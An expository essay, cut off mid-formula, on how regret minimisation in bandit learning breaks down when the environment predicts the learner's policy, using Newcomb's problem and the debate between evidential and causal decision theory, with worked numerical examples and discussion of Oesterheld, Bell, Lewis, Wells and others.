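# Regret minimisation when the environment predicts the agent: what goes wrong with the counterfactuals, and what could replace it

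## Background: learning from reward, regret and Newcomb's problem

Regret minimisation is a way to design and evaluate algorithms that learn from experience. A learner repeatedly makes a choice and receives a reward. Its regret is the difference between the total reward it received and what it would have received by choosing in some other way. Much of the theory of online learning is about algorithms whose regret provably grows slowly, even when no one knows in advance how the rewards will be generated.

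The words "would have earned" introduce a counterfactual, a claim about a choice that the learner did not make. This usually causes no problem. A small investor's purchase on Monday does not affect Tuesday's share prices, so anyone can look up what it would have earned. But sometimes the reward depends on a prediction of the learner's own choice, as in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has divided philosophers since 1969. People then disagree about what the other choice would have earned, and a learner can have low regret but still receive a low reward.

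### Repeated decisions and regret

In each round the learner picks one of a set of actions and sees a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy is the rule or probability distribution it uses to choose actions. Such problems are called multi-armed bandit problems, after the traditional example of a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Many papers count losses instead of rewards, but as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out, replacing each reward r by a loss of 1 − r does not change the problem.

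The kind of feedback the learner gets matters a good deal. With full feedback, it learns at the end of each round what reward every option would have given. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of someone who invests a dollar in one stock each morning and can see the prices of all the stocks in the evening. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, like the gambler, who learns nothing about the machines they didn't play.

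External regret compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. Write rₜ(a) for the reward that action a brings in round t, and aₜ for the action the learner took. After T rounds,

Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

The first term is the total reward of the best single action, and the second is the total reward the learner received. Here is a small example with two actions and five rounds. All ten rewards in the table are fixed before the learner's first move.

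| Round | Reward of A | Reward of B | Learner's choice | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.7 | 2.4 | | 2.0 |

Always playing A would have given a total reward of 2.7, and always playing B 2.4. The learner received 2.0, so its external regret is 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7, or 0.14 per round. Under bandit feedback the learner could not calculate this, since it saw only half of the entries. Its regret is still well defined, because the table also contains the counterfactual rewards it did not see.

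A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round, Regret(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows (game theorists call this Hannan consistency). This property is useful for a table like this one, because 2.7 is exactly what a learner would have collected by playing A five times. In the long run, a no-regret learner therefore does as well per round as if it had known from the start which single action would turn out best. The guarantee also needs no assumption about how the entries are related. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, motivate this with the example of choosing a route for data packets through a network, where the performance of each route probably follows no stable distribution and the right statistical assumptions may be impossible to find.

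The benchmark is fairly modest, though. Someone who picked the better action in every round of the table would have earned 3.6, but external regret compares the learner only with the best fixed action. The stronger comparison would be unworkable because, as Auer and colleagues observe, no learner can keep its regret small against every possible sequence of actions for every assignment of rewards. As a result, when all fixed actions do badly, a learner can do badly too and still have no regret.

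### How algorithms achieve low regret

With full feedback, multiplicative weights, or Hedge, is a simple method that is enough. The learner gives every action a weight of 1. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by exp(η·r), where r is that action's reward in the round and η is a small learning rate. It then draws its next action with probabilities proportional to the weights. In the table above, with η set to one half, the first round would raise the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.55. Actions with consistently high rewards come to dominate, but no single round can change the probabilities very much.

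Under bandit feedback most of the numbers for this update are missing. Exp3, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, fills the gap with estimates. With K actions, weights w(a) that sum to W, and an exploration rate γ, it plays action a with probability

p(a) = (1 − γ)·w(a)/W + γ/K.

The second term makes sure that Exp3 tries every action now and then; otherwise an action with a poor start might never be tried again. Exp3 then credits the chosen action with its reward divided by the probability of choosing it, credits all other actions with zero, and multiplies each action's weight by exp(γ/K times its credit). The credits are noisy, but dividing by the probability makes them correct in expectation. In round 1, for example, both actions have probability one half. If the learner draws A, it credits A with 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if it draws B, it credits A with zero. The average is 0.6, the true reward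 of A.

Auer and colleagues prove that, for a suitable γ, the expected regret of Exp3 is at most 2.63·√(TK ln K), whatever the table contains. Because of the square root, the bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds it is about 310, or 0.031 per round; with a million rounds it is about 3,100, or 0.0031 per round. (For the five rounds above it is nearly 7, which is more than anyone could lose, so it tells us nothing there.) Auer and colleagues also show that for any algorithm and any T there are reward distributions that force an expected regret of order √(KT), so no algorithm can do much better. Full feedback does not improve the dependence on T. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) report in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that Hedge has a regret of order √T, with a matching lower bound.

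### Oblivious and adaptive environments

All of this assumed that the table was fixed before the learner acted. Such an environment is called oblivious. Its rewards may follow any pattern, but they do not depend on what the learner did in earlier rounds. In an adaptive environment, they may. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an example of an oblivious environment and competition with other traders on the stock market as an example of an adaptive one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, however, treat the stock market as oblivious for an investor whose trades are too small to affect prices measurably. The same market would be adaptive for a fund whose purchases drive prices up.

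In an adaptive environment, the reward in round t is a function of the whole history, rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), and the usual definition of external regret becomes

Regret(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The comparison changes only the current action and leaves the history as the learner made it. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that the first term therefore describes a strange situation, in which the environment responds to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly plays a different sequence. No learner could be in that situation, so it is hard to see why its total should be the standard. Arora et al. instead propose policy regret, which compares the learner's total with what the fixed action would have earned had the learner played it all along.

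The algorithms still have regret guarantees in adaptive environments. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) cites a result that, even when rewards depend on past choices, the regret of an Exp3 variant grows with high probability only as the square root of the number of rounds. But regret no longer measures how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the best single action, as it did with a fixed table of rewards, because different choices could have changed the later rewards.

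Even here, the environment responds only to the learner's past actions, so the reward for each option in round t is fixed before the learner acts in that round. With a predictor, the rewards depend on a forecast of the choice the learner is about to make.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in a 1969 essay. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

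| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random, so the agent cannot avoid the problem by tossing a coin.

The argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both.

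The argument for one-boxing goes by expected value. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work it out for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000·p exceeds 1,001,000·(1 − p) + 1,000·p, which is true for any p above 0.5005, barely better than chance. Here, "right 90 per cent of the time" means the probability of a correct forecast given the agent's choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that the phrase could equally mean the probability of the choice given the forecast, and one figure does not follow from the other.

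Each argument has a theory of rational choice behind it. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It weighs each outcome by the probability of the state s given the act,

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a)·u(a, s),

where u is the value of the outcome. That is the calculation just made, and it favours one box. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes to David Lewis, one considers the possible ways k in which things may depend causally on the act, and weighs them by probabilities that are the same for every act:

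U(a) = Σₖ P(k)·u(a, k).

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box. If q is the agent's probability that the box contains $1,000,000, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000·q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000·q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory, as it is under dominance reasoning.

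Both camps accept that dominance reasoning is not always safe. A student might argue that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is a waste of effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. She mistakenly treats passing as settled when it depends on whether she studies. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook that uses this example, traces the dispute to the kind of independence that dominance reasoning requires. Evidential decision theory requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, which fails in Newcomb's problem, while causal decision theory requires only causal independence, which holds. Each side therefore accuses the other of something like the student's error.

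Nozick's reason for siding with causal influence was a medical case, which he repeated in 1974 in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than an athlete, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose athletics for that reason, since no career can change who his father was. He acknowledged, however, that whatever makes the medical case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

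One argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave with more money. Causal decision theorists accept this, and Nozick stresses that a two-boxer fully expects to end up with only $1,000 but still thinks two-boxing is right. Causal decision theorists usually reply that one-boxers are rich because they were offered a better choice, between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and that they took the worse option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they can also grant that someone who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while holding that the act is irrational once the prediction has been made. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the column, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Philosophers have not reached a consensus since.

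Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), treat Newcomb's problem as a learning problem in which the reward depends on the learner's policy as well as on the action it takes. They give self-driving cars as a real example. If other drivers know that a type of car always drives cautiously, they may cut in front of it more often, so the value of caution on any one trip depends on how the car drives in general.

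Suppose a learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and in this round it took both boxes and found $1,000. To compute its regret, we need to know the reward it would have received from one-boxing. External regret holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as the dominance argument does, so one-boxing would have brought nothing. If we let the prediction change with the choice, one-boxing would very probably have brought $1 million. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives neither answer and defines rewards only for the options the learner takes. Which facts, if any, should we hold fixed when asking what the other choice would have paid?

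## A version of Newcomb's problem in which the lowest regret brings the lowest reward

A small numerical version of Newcomb's problem makes clear how much depends on the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues present it in an appendix, as part of their case against requiring rational agents to minimise regret. Action 1 corresponds to taking one box and action 2 to taking both. The learner's policy takes action 1 with probability p. The environment knows p when it sets the rewards, but it cannot foresee which action the learner will draw. The two actions pay

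r(1) = 1/4 + p/2

r(2) = 1/4 + p/2 + p/4.

The term p/2 corresponds to the $1 million in the opaque box. It grows with the probability of action 1, and the learner gets this amount whichever action it draws. The extra p/4 for action 2 corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box.

Both actions bring 1/4 + p/2, and the learner collects the extra p/4 only when it draws action 2, which happens with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore

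E(p) = 1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)·p/4.

The slope of this function is 3/4 − p/2, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. Taking action 1 more often therefore always increases the reward, and the best policy is to take it every time.

To calculate external regret, we hold p fixed inside both reward formulas and change only the action. Action 2 then comes out ahead for every p above 0. The regret per round is

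r(2) − E(p) = p/4 − (1 − p)·p/4 = p²/4.

The expected regret is the probability of taking action 1 (p) times the reward that action 1 forgoes (p/4). It rises with p, so always taking action 2 gives the lowest regret.

Oesterheld and colleagues get the same result for the competitive ratio, another common measure of online algorithms. It divides the reward of the best action by the reward obtained, so 1 is the best possible value and higher values are worse. In this problem it equals (1 + 3p)/(1 + 3p − p²).

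| p | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Expected reward | Regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

In the last row, regret compares the learner's 0.75 with a reward of 1 that no policy can earn. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 only when the learner is certain to take action 1, and a learner that switched to action 2 for good would get 0.25. In the five-round table of the previous section, by contrast, a learner could have earned the benchmark.

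### How a no-regret learner reaches the lowest reward

Suppose a learner plays this problem repeatedly using multiplicative weights, starting from p = 1/2 with learning rate η = 1/2. It has full feedback, so after each round it learns the reward for each action at the current p.

In the first round, action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 2 gives 0.625. The learner multiplies the weight of action 1 by exp(0.25), about 1.284, and the weight of action 2 by exp(0.3125), about 1.367. This lowers p to 0.484. The environment sets the next rewards according to the new p, so both fall, to 0.492 and 0.613. Action 2 still has the higher reward, and p falls again, to 0.469.

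Each round multiplies the ratio of the two weights, p/(1 − p), by exp(−η·p/4). That factor is below 1 whenever p is above 0, so p falls in every round. The fall slows as p gets smaller, because the gap between the two actions shrinks with it. After 100 rounds, p is about 0.08 and the expected reward has dropped from 0.56 to 0.31. After 1,000 rounds, p is about 0.008 and the expected reward is 0.256.

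The learner receives the information that things are getting worse, but its update rule does not use it. When p falls, the term p/2 falls for both actions. This reduces the growth of both weights by the same factor, which cancels when the learner converts them into probabilities. Only the difference between the actions affects p, and it always favours action 2.

Other no-regret learning rules do no better. Since regret is p²/4 per round, a learner's average regret can go to zero only if the averages of p² and p do too. The average reward then approaches 0.25, the lowest value in the table. A learner with an average regret of 0.01 per round has an average p of at most 0.2 and an average reward of at most 0.39. A learner that always takes action 1 gets 0.75 in every round, with a regret of 0.25.

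Someone who thinks two-boxing is rational may see nothing wrong here, since action 2 pays more in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial and suggest that other cases may be more convincing. In one of them, action 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 as before and action 2 pays the same. Every learner then has zero regret, because switching actions at a fixed p never changes the reward. Yet a learner that always takes action 1 gets 0.75 per round, and one that always takes action 2 gets 0.25. Low regret gives no reason to prefer the policy that earns three times as much, though it doesn't favour the worse policy either.

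They also describe a kind of problem in which a high reward requires taking some action with only a small probability. A regret minimiser will then take that action with too high a probability in a lasting share of the rounds. Suppose, for example, that action 1 gives a reward of 1 if its probability is at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always gives 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But under that policy action 1 gives 1 in every round, so the regret is 0.45 per round. The learner can remove this regret only by exceeding the limit of 0.1 in at least half of the rounds, which makes action 1 look worse. In those rounds its average reward is less than 0.45, so its overall average can't be higher than 0.5.

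### Predicting the act and predicting the policy

All of these results assume that the environment responds to the probabilities in the learner's policy. If it correctly predicted the action itself instead, p in the formulas would be 1 when the learner was about to take action 1 and 0 when it was about to take action 2. Action 1 would then always bring a reward of 0.75 and action 2 a reward of 0.25. This would be an easy bandit problem, because the reward would depend only on the action.

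Bell and colleagues make this point about Newcomb's problem in general. If the predictor forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the environment fails to foresee, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the policy. If the predictor is accurate enough, a learner that averages the rewards it has received will then find that taking one box brings more. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy writes that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to take one box "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The choice does not physically fill the box, but the learner comes to believe that it does because nothing in its experience contradicts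 this.

However, the kind of feedback matters here. Suppose that after each round someone opens both boxes and tells the learner what the other choice would have paid with the same contents. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead in every round, whichever choice the learner made, so a learner using multiplicative weights moves towards two-boxing even if the predictor is perfect. The learner that sees only its own rewards does better because it receives no counterfactual rewards.

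If the predictor knows the learner's action probabilities, limited feedback no longer helps in this way. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full with probability p, the learner's probability of taking one box. If the box is full, one box pays 10 and two boxes pay 15; otherwise one box pays 0 and two boxes pay 5. For any given p, two-boxing pays 5 more on average, and a learner that sometimes takes each action will observe this. Its expected reward is 5 + 5p and its regret is 5p, so each extra unit of reward comes with exactly one extra unit of regret. Bell and colleagues consider this version more realistic for AI systems, because a program can at least draw its actions pseudo-randomly, while anyone who knows its source code may know the distribution it draws from.

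Kosoy adds that a predictor can predict acts perfectly only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to the agent's random bits. She also thinks the version in which the predictor predicts probabilities is harder to learn. A learner sees which action it drew and what it received, but it cannot learn from a single round what it would have received under a different policy.

Real predictors may fall somewhere in between. A predictor who cannot extract exact probabilities from an agent's code can still estimate them by running the code several times. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which the predictor forecasts each action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the agent's probability of taking it, and otherwise concludes that the agent randomises. A predictor would do this if it ran the code four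 times and forecast an action only when all four runs agreed. If an agent took an action 90 per cent of the time, the predictor would forecast that action only 66 per cent of the time, so a little randomness can change the prediction a lot.

Another intermediate case appears in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). A predictor of accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

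p·(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 0.5, the probability that the opaque box holds the prize is one half whatever the policy. At α = 1 it is p, as in the version by Bell and colleagues. If the prize is B and the transparent box holds $1, raising p from 0 to 1 increases the expected prize by B·(2α − 1) and costs $1. One-boxing is the better policy when B·(2α − 1) is greater than 1. The experiment used an infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case that its hypotheses allow, and gave it full information about the reward structure. The agent consistently chose the best policy as the predictor's accuracy varied. Minimising external regret would favour two-boxing at every accuracy, because taking both boxes always adds $1 to whatever the opaque box holds.

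Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, shows that even a calculation with ordinary conditional probabilities depends on what the predictor knows. In this version, the predictor forms a probability ω that the player will take one box, and then fills the opaque box with exactly that probability. The player has her own probability q that she will take one box. If the predictor has all her information and possibly more, the laws of probability imply that

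P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes) = Var(ω)/(q·(1 − q)),

where Var(ω) is the variance of the predictor's estimate from the player's point of view. If the predictor knows only what she knows, ω equals q for certain, the variance is zero and her choice is no evidence about the box. She should then take both boxes, even by the evidential calculation. If the predictor is almost omniscient, ω is always close to 0 or 1, the difference is close to 1 and she should take one. With a million in one box, a thousand in the other and q = 1/2, the variance only has to exceed 0.00025. That corresponds to a predictor whose estimate typically differs from hers by 1.6 percentage points.

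In the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the environment has access to p but to no other information about the draw. A learner that also knows its own p therefore learns nothing about the rewards from seeing which action it drew. Given p, action 2 is better by p/4 under both evidential and causal decision theory. The two theories can differ only if the learner is uncertain about p or is choosing p itself. The disagreement about this example is therefore partly about whether we should evaluate the single draw or the policy behind it, so it differs somewhat from the familiar one between one-boxers and two-boxers.

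### Why causal decision theorists are not troubled by the lower reward

Causal decision theorists can accept every number in the table and still think that regret measures the right thing. The environment sets both rewards before the learner draws an action, so drawing action 1 doesn't raise them, and it gives up p/4. They can conclude that a measure of how well the learner chose should hold the rewards fixed, as external regret does. On this view, learners with high regret end up richer, as one-boxers do, because they were offered more.

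The standard statement of this defence is Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, in which one-boxers with their millions ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they are not rich. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes this point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that someone who predicts behaviour well and generously rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis prefers to say that irrationality is "pre-rewarded", to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward. James Joyce endorsed the reply in a 1999 book on the foundations of causal decision theory.

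Gibbard and Harper also had an argument meant to persuade one-boxers. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* retells it as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. In an earlier game, both boxes were transparent. Erica saw an empty box next to the $1,000 and took both. Another player, Fred, saw a million and took only that, leaving the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred made a mistake, although he ended up far richer than she did. So even a one-boxer must admit that the richer player is sometimes the less rational one. Erica replies that she and Fred had different evidence and therefore faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same choice in the final game.

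Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, uses an analogy to explain what is wrong with the taunt. Suppose the million goes to people with blue eyes, whatever they choose, and that blue-eyed people also tend to take only one box. One-boxers will then be much richer on average. But everyone agrees that a player who knows her own eye colour should take both boxes, and that the rich players are rich because of their eyes. Wells argues that Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor works from brain scans, because some feature of the brain brings both the million and a tendency to one-box. We can judge who chooses well by comparing the players' wealth only if they had equal opportunities.

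Evidential decision theorists will answer that a player who knows her eye colour learns nothing about the million from her own choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is strong evidence about it. Wells accepts this difference and notes that evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in the eye-colour case. The analogy therefore explains why wealth can be a poor guide to rationality, but it cannot by itself establish that wealth is a poor guide in Newcomb's problem.

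Gallow's dialogue leads to a measure of performance with the same form as external regret. Write R(A | B) for the average return of choosing A in the long run of situations that someone who chooses B should expect:

R(A | B) = Σₖ P(k | B)·u(A, k).

Erica compares each option in its own long run, R(one | one) with R(two | two), and gets the familiar $900,000 against $101,000. Chloe objects that the one-boxer's long run simply contains more money. She ends up judging each option by what its alternative would have brought in the same long run:

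loss(A) = R(not A | A) − R(A | A).

In the long run that a one-boxer expects, taking both boxes would bring $901,000 on average, so one-boxing has a loss of $1,000. In the long run that a two-boxer expects, taking one box would bring $100,000 on average, so two-boxing has a loss of −$1,000. Chloe compares this to how we judge an investor who inherited a fortune. We look at what the investments added, because the inheritance was already there. She also imagines that the predictor paid the million into the player's bank account the day before, so the player only has to decide whether to take the $1,000. Nothing relevant has changed, but it now seems more natural to say that a player who refuses the $1,000 has thrown it away.

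Gallow has Erica point out a drawback of this measure. A player may take one of two envelopes, X and Y. Y contains $20. X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, forecast that the player would take Y, and nothing otherwise.

| Choice | Average return | What the other envelope would have brought | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

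Chloe must take envelope X, which has the smaller loss but half the return of the other envelope. Neither envelope is better under every prediction, so she can't appeal to dominance as she could with the boxes. She accepts this result because, she says, a rational player looks at the wealth that her choices create, and may still end up poor because of the world she is in.

### Replies on behalf of one-boxers

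*Two-boxing is irrational* objects to the aim that such a measure gives the agent. It argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify the decision only by the aim of "getting more than I would if I were to one-box", and it denies that this is an intelligible aim to pursue for its own sake. A one-boxer can simply say that she wants to be rich. The causal decision theorist also wants to be rich, and would say that anyone finds out which act helps by comparing it with the other choice.

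Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. His argument draws on the debate about free will. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who acts on his own initiative while a bystander, Black, is ready to make him act that way if he shows signs of doing anything else. Black never intervenes, but many philosophers agree with Frankfurt that Jones could not have done otherwise.

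Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press button M, which normally pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that always occurs shortly before a decision to press M. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1 million. Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses O, the pattern never occurs, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he had the opportunity to press M, which nobody would have stopped him from doing, and no opportunity to press M without getting the million, which Black was ready to prevent.

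Ahmed stresses that the argument is conditional. A two-boxer can answer that Black had not reprogrammed anything when Jones chose, so pressing M would have paid nothing. But this amounts to saying that Black's mere readiness to intervene does not remove opportunities, and a two-boxer who says this must also say it about Frankfurt's original example. That is a problem only for those who find Frankfurt's example convincing.

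Two-boxers have also tried to use the taunt against one-boxers, which Lewis thought was impossible. He imagined a predictor who puts the million in the box only for people who will make the choice that evidential decision theory counts as irrational. Once the predictor announces this, making that choice becomes excellent news and therefore rational by evidential standards, so the story contradicts itself. Evidential decision theorists can therefore never expect, at the moment of choice, that the irrational option will be richly rewarded. They can consistently reject the moral that Lewis drew from Gibbard and Harper, and he regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

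Wells tries to do better with a two-stage problem. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has already forecast which she will do and set a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if it contains the bill and the forecast was "pay". In the other two cases, another coin toss sets the light. The player may look at the light for free before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

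Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. By evidential reasoning, paying for the box would mean that it certainly contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000, while taking it for free would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an average gain of about $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an average loss of about $3,667 and taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000. The evidential decision theorist will therefore pay $3,000 for the box whatever the light shows. She can foresee this, and before looking she prefers to take the box for free, so she pays $2,000 not to look. She loses $1,000 on average. The causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determined what was in the box for both of them, so Wells concludes that they had equal opportunities and that this time the difference in wealth does reflect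 the quality of their choices.

One objection is that the evidential decision theorist would lose nothing if she could bind herself in advance to look at the light and still take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist cannot bind himself either, so this inability cannot explain why only she loses money. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which the claim is true. The example can yield four different problems, and in each of them evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal ones. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities as evidential ones and end up with less. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed's central complaint is that the players begin with different evidence, because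 each knows which theory she will follow at the second stage.

Weatherson is not convinced, because the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original taunt was unfair too. He then adds a game in which the players' beliefs do not differ in this way. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A predictor who has forecast her strategy, but has not seen the coin, guesses how it landed.

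| Coin | Announcement | Payoff if the guess is heads | Payoff if the guess is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, "up" is clearly best. After tails, the evidential decision theorist compares what she can expect if the predictor has foreseen her strategy. Saying "down" reveals the coin's result and brings 44, while saying "up" reveals nothing and brings 34 on average. She says "down" and averages 42 over the whole game. Under a version of causal decision theory that Gallow defends, the player says "up" after either result. The predictor then has to guess at random, and she averages 127, mainly because of the 400.

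Weatherson doesn't take this as a refutation of evidential decision theory. The evidential player would do better if the 400 were less than 60, yet that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends saying after tails, the only point at which the two players differ. He concludes that evidential decision theorists cannot consistently use the taunt, because for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some problem. Similarly, Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the taunt does not resolve the debate over causal decision theory.

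### Does the objection to regret depend on one-boxing being rational?

The taunt depends on the premise that a rational choice is one with the highest average return, given that one makes it. Wells points out that this restates evidential decision theory, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that theory. The causal decision theorist needs the premise that an agent deserves no credit for anything its choice does not cause, which is weaker than the dominance principle in the usual argument for two-boxing. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, claim that the dominance principle has counterexamples, but they still defend two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. Neither premise follows from anything the other side accepts, so for the single choice in front of the boxes, Lewis's description of a standoff seems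 to me the one that later exchanges have undermined least.

A learning algorithm, however, makes more than one choice. In the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the environment reads p before it sets the rewards, so p causally influences them. Someone who decides which algorithm to install, before any prediction, can raise every later reward by choosing one that takes action 1. Causal decision theory recommends doing so, for the same reason that it allows a person who sees Newcomb's problem coming to cultivate a disposition to one-box. Weatherson objects to the taunt because it concerns which theory one would have been best off adopting at the start. He considers this the wrong question to ask about an act, but it is the right one for the designer of a learning algorithm.

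The causal defence also assumes that one-boxing in the first game does not cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing in the second. Chloe, in Gallow's dialogue, makes this assumption and says that she would reconsider if it were false. It often is false for a learner. Under bandit feedback, the learner's current action and reward change its weights, which change its next policy, and the environment responds to that policy. External regret leaves out all of these effects.

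The objection to regret as a standard for policies therefore still holds even if two-boxing is rational. It does not show that regret misjudges a single draw once the rewards are fixed. The variant in which both actions pay 1/4 + p/2 separates these two questions most clearly, because a causal decision theorist has no reason there to prefer action 2 even for a single draw. Always taking action 1 gives up nothing in any round and earns three times as much as always taking action 2, but both policies have zero external regret.

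## Problems in which no deterministic learner can have low regret

In the examples so far, a learner could always bring its regret down to zero, even if doing so reduced its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a problem, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which a deterministic learner cannot do this. An artificial agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky one. The risky option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

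| Program's choice | Safe option pays | Risky option pays | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Regret is 1/2 in both rows. No program can get the 1 in the first row, because the risky option yields 1 only for programs that don't choose it.

A learner that faces the offer repeatedly can lower its regret a little by varying its choices. Suppose it takes the risky option in a share f of the rounds. It then earns (1 − f)/2 per round on average. The safe option would have earned 1/2 per round, and the risky option 1 − f, since it pays 1 whenever the learner plays safe. The average regret is therefore

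max(1/2, 1 − f) − (1 − f)/2,

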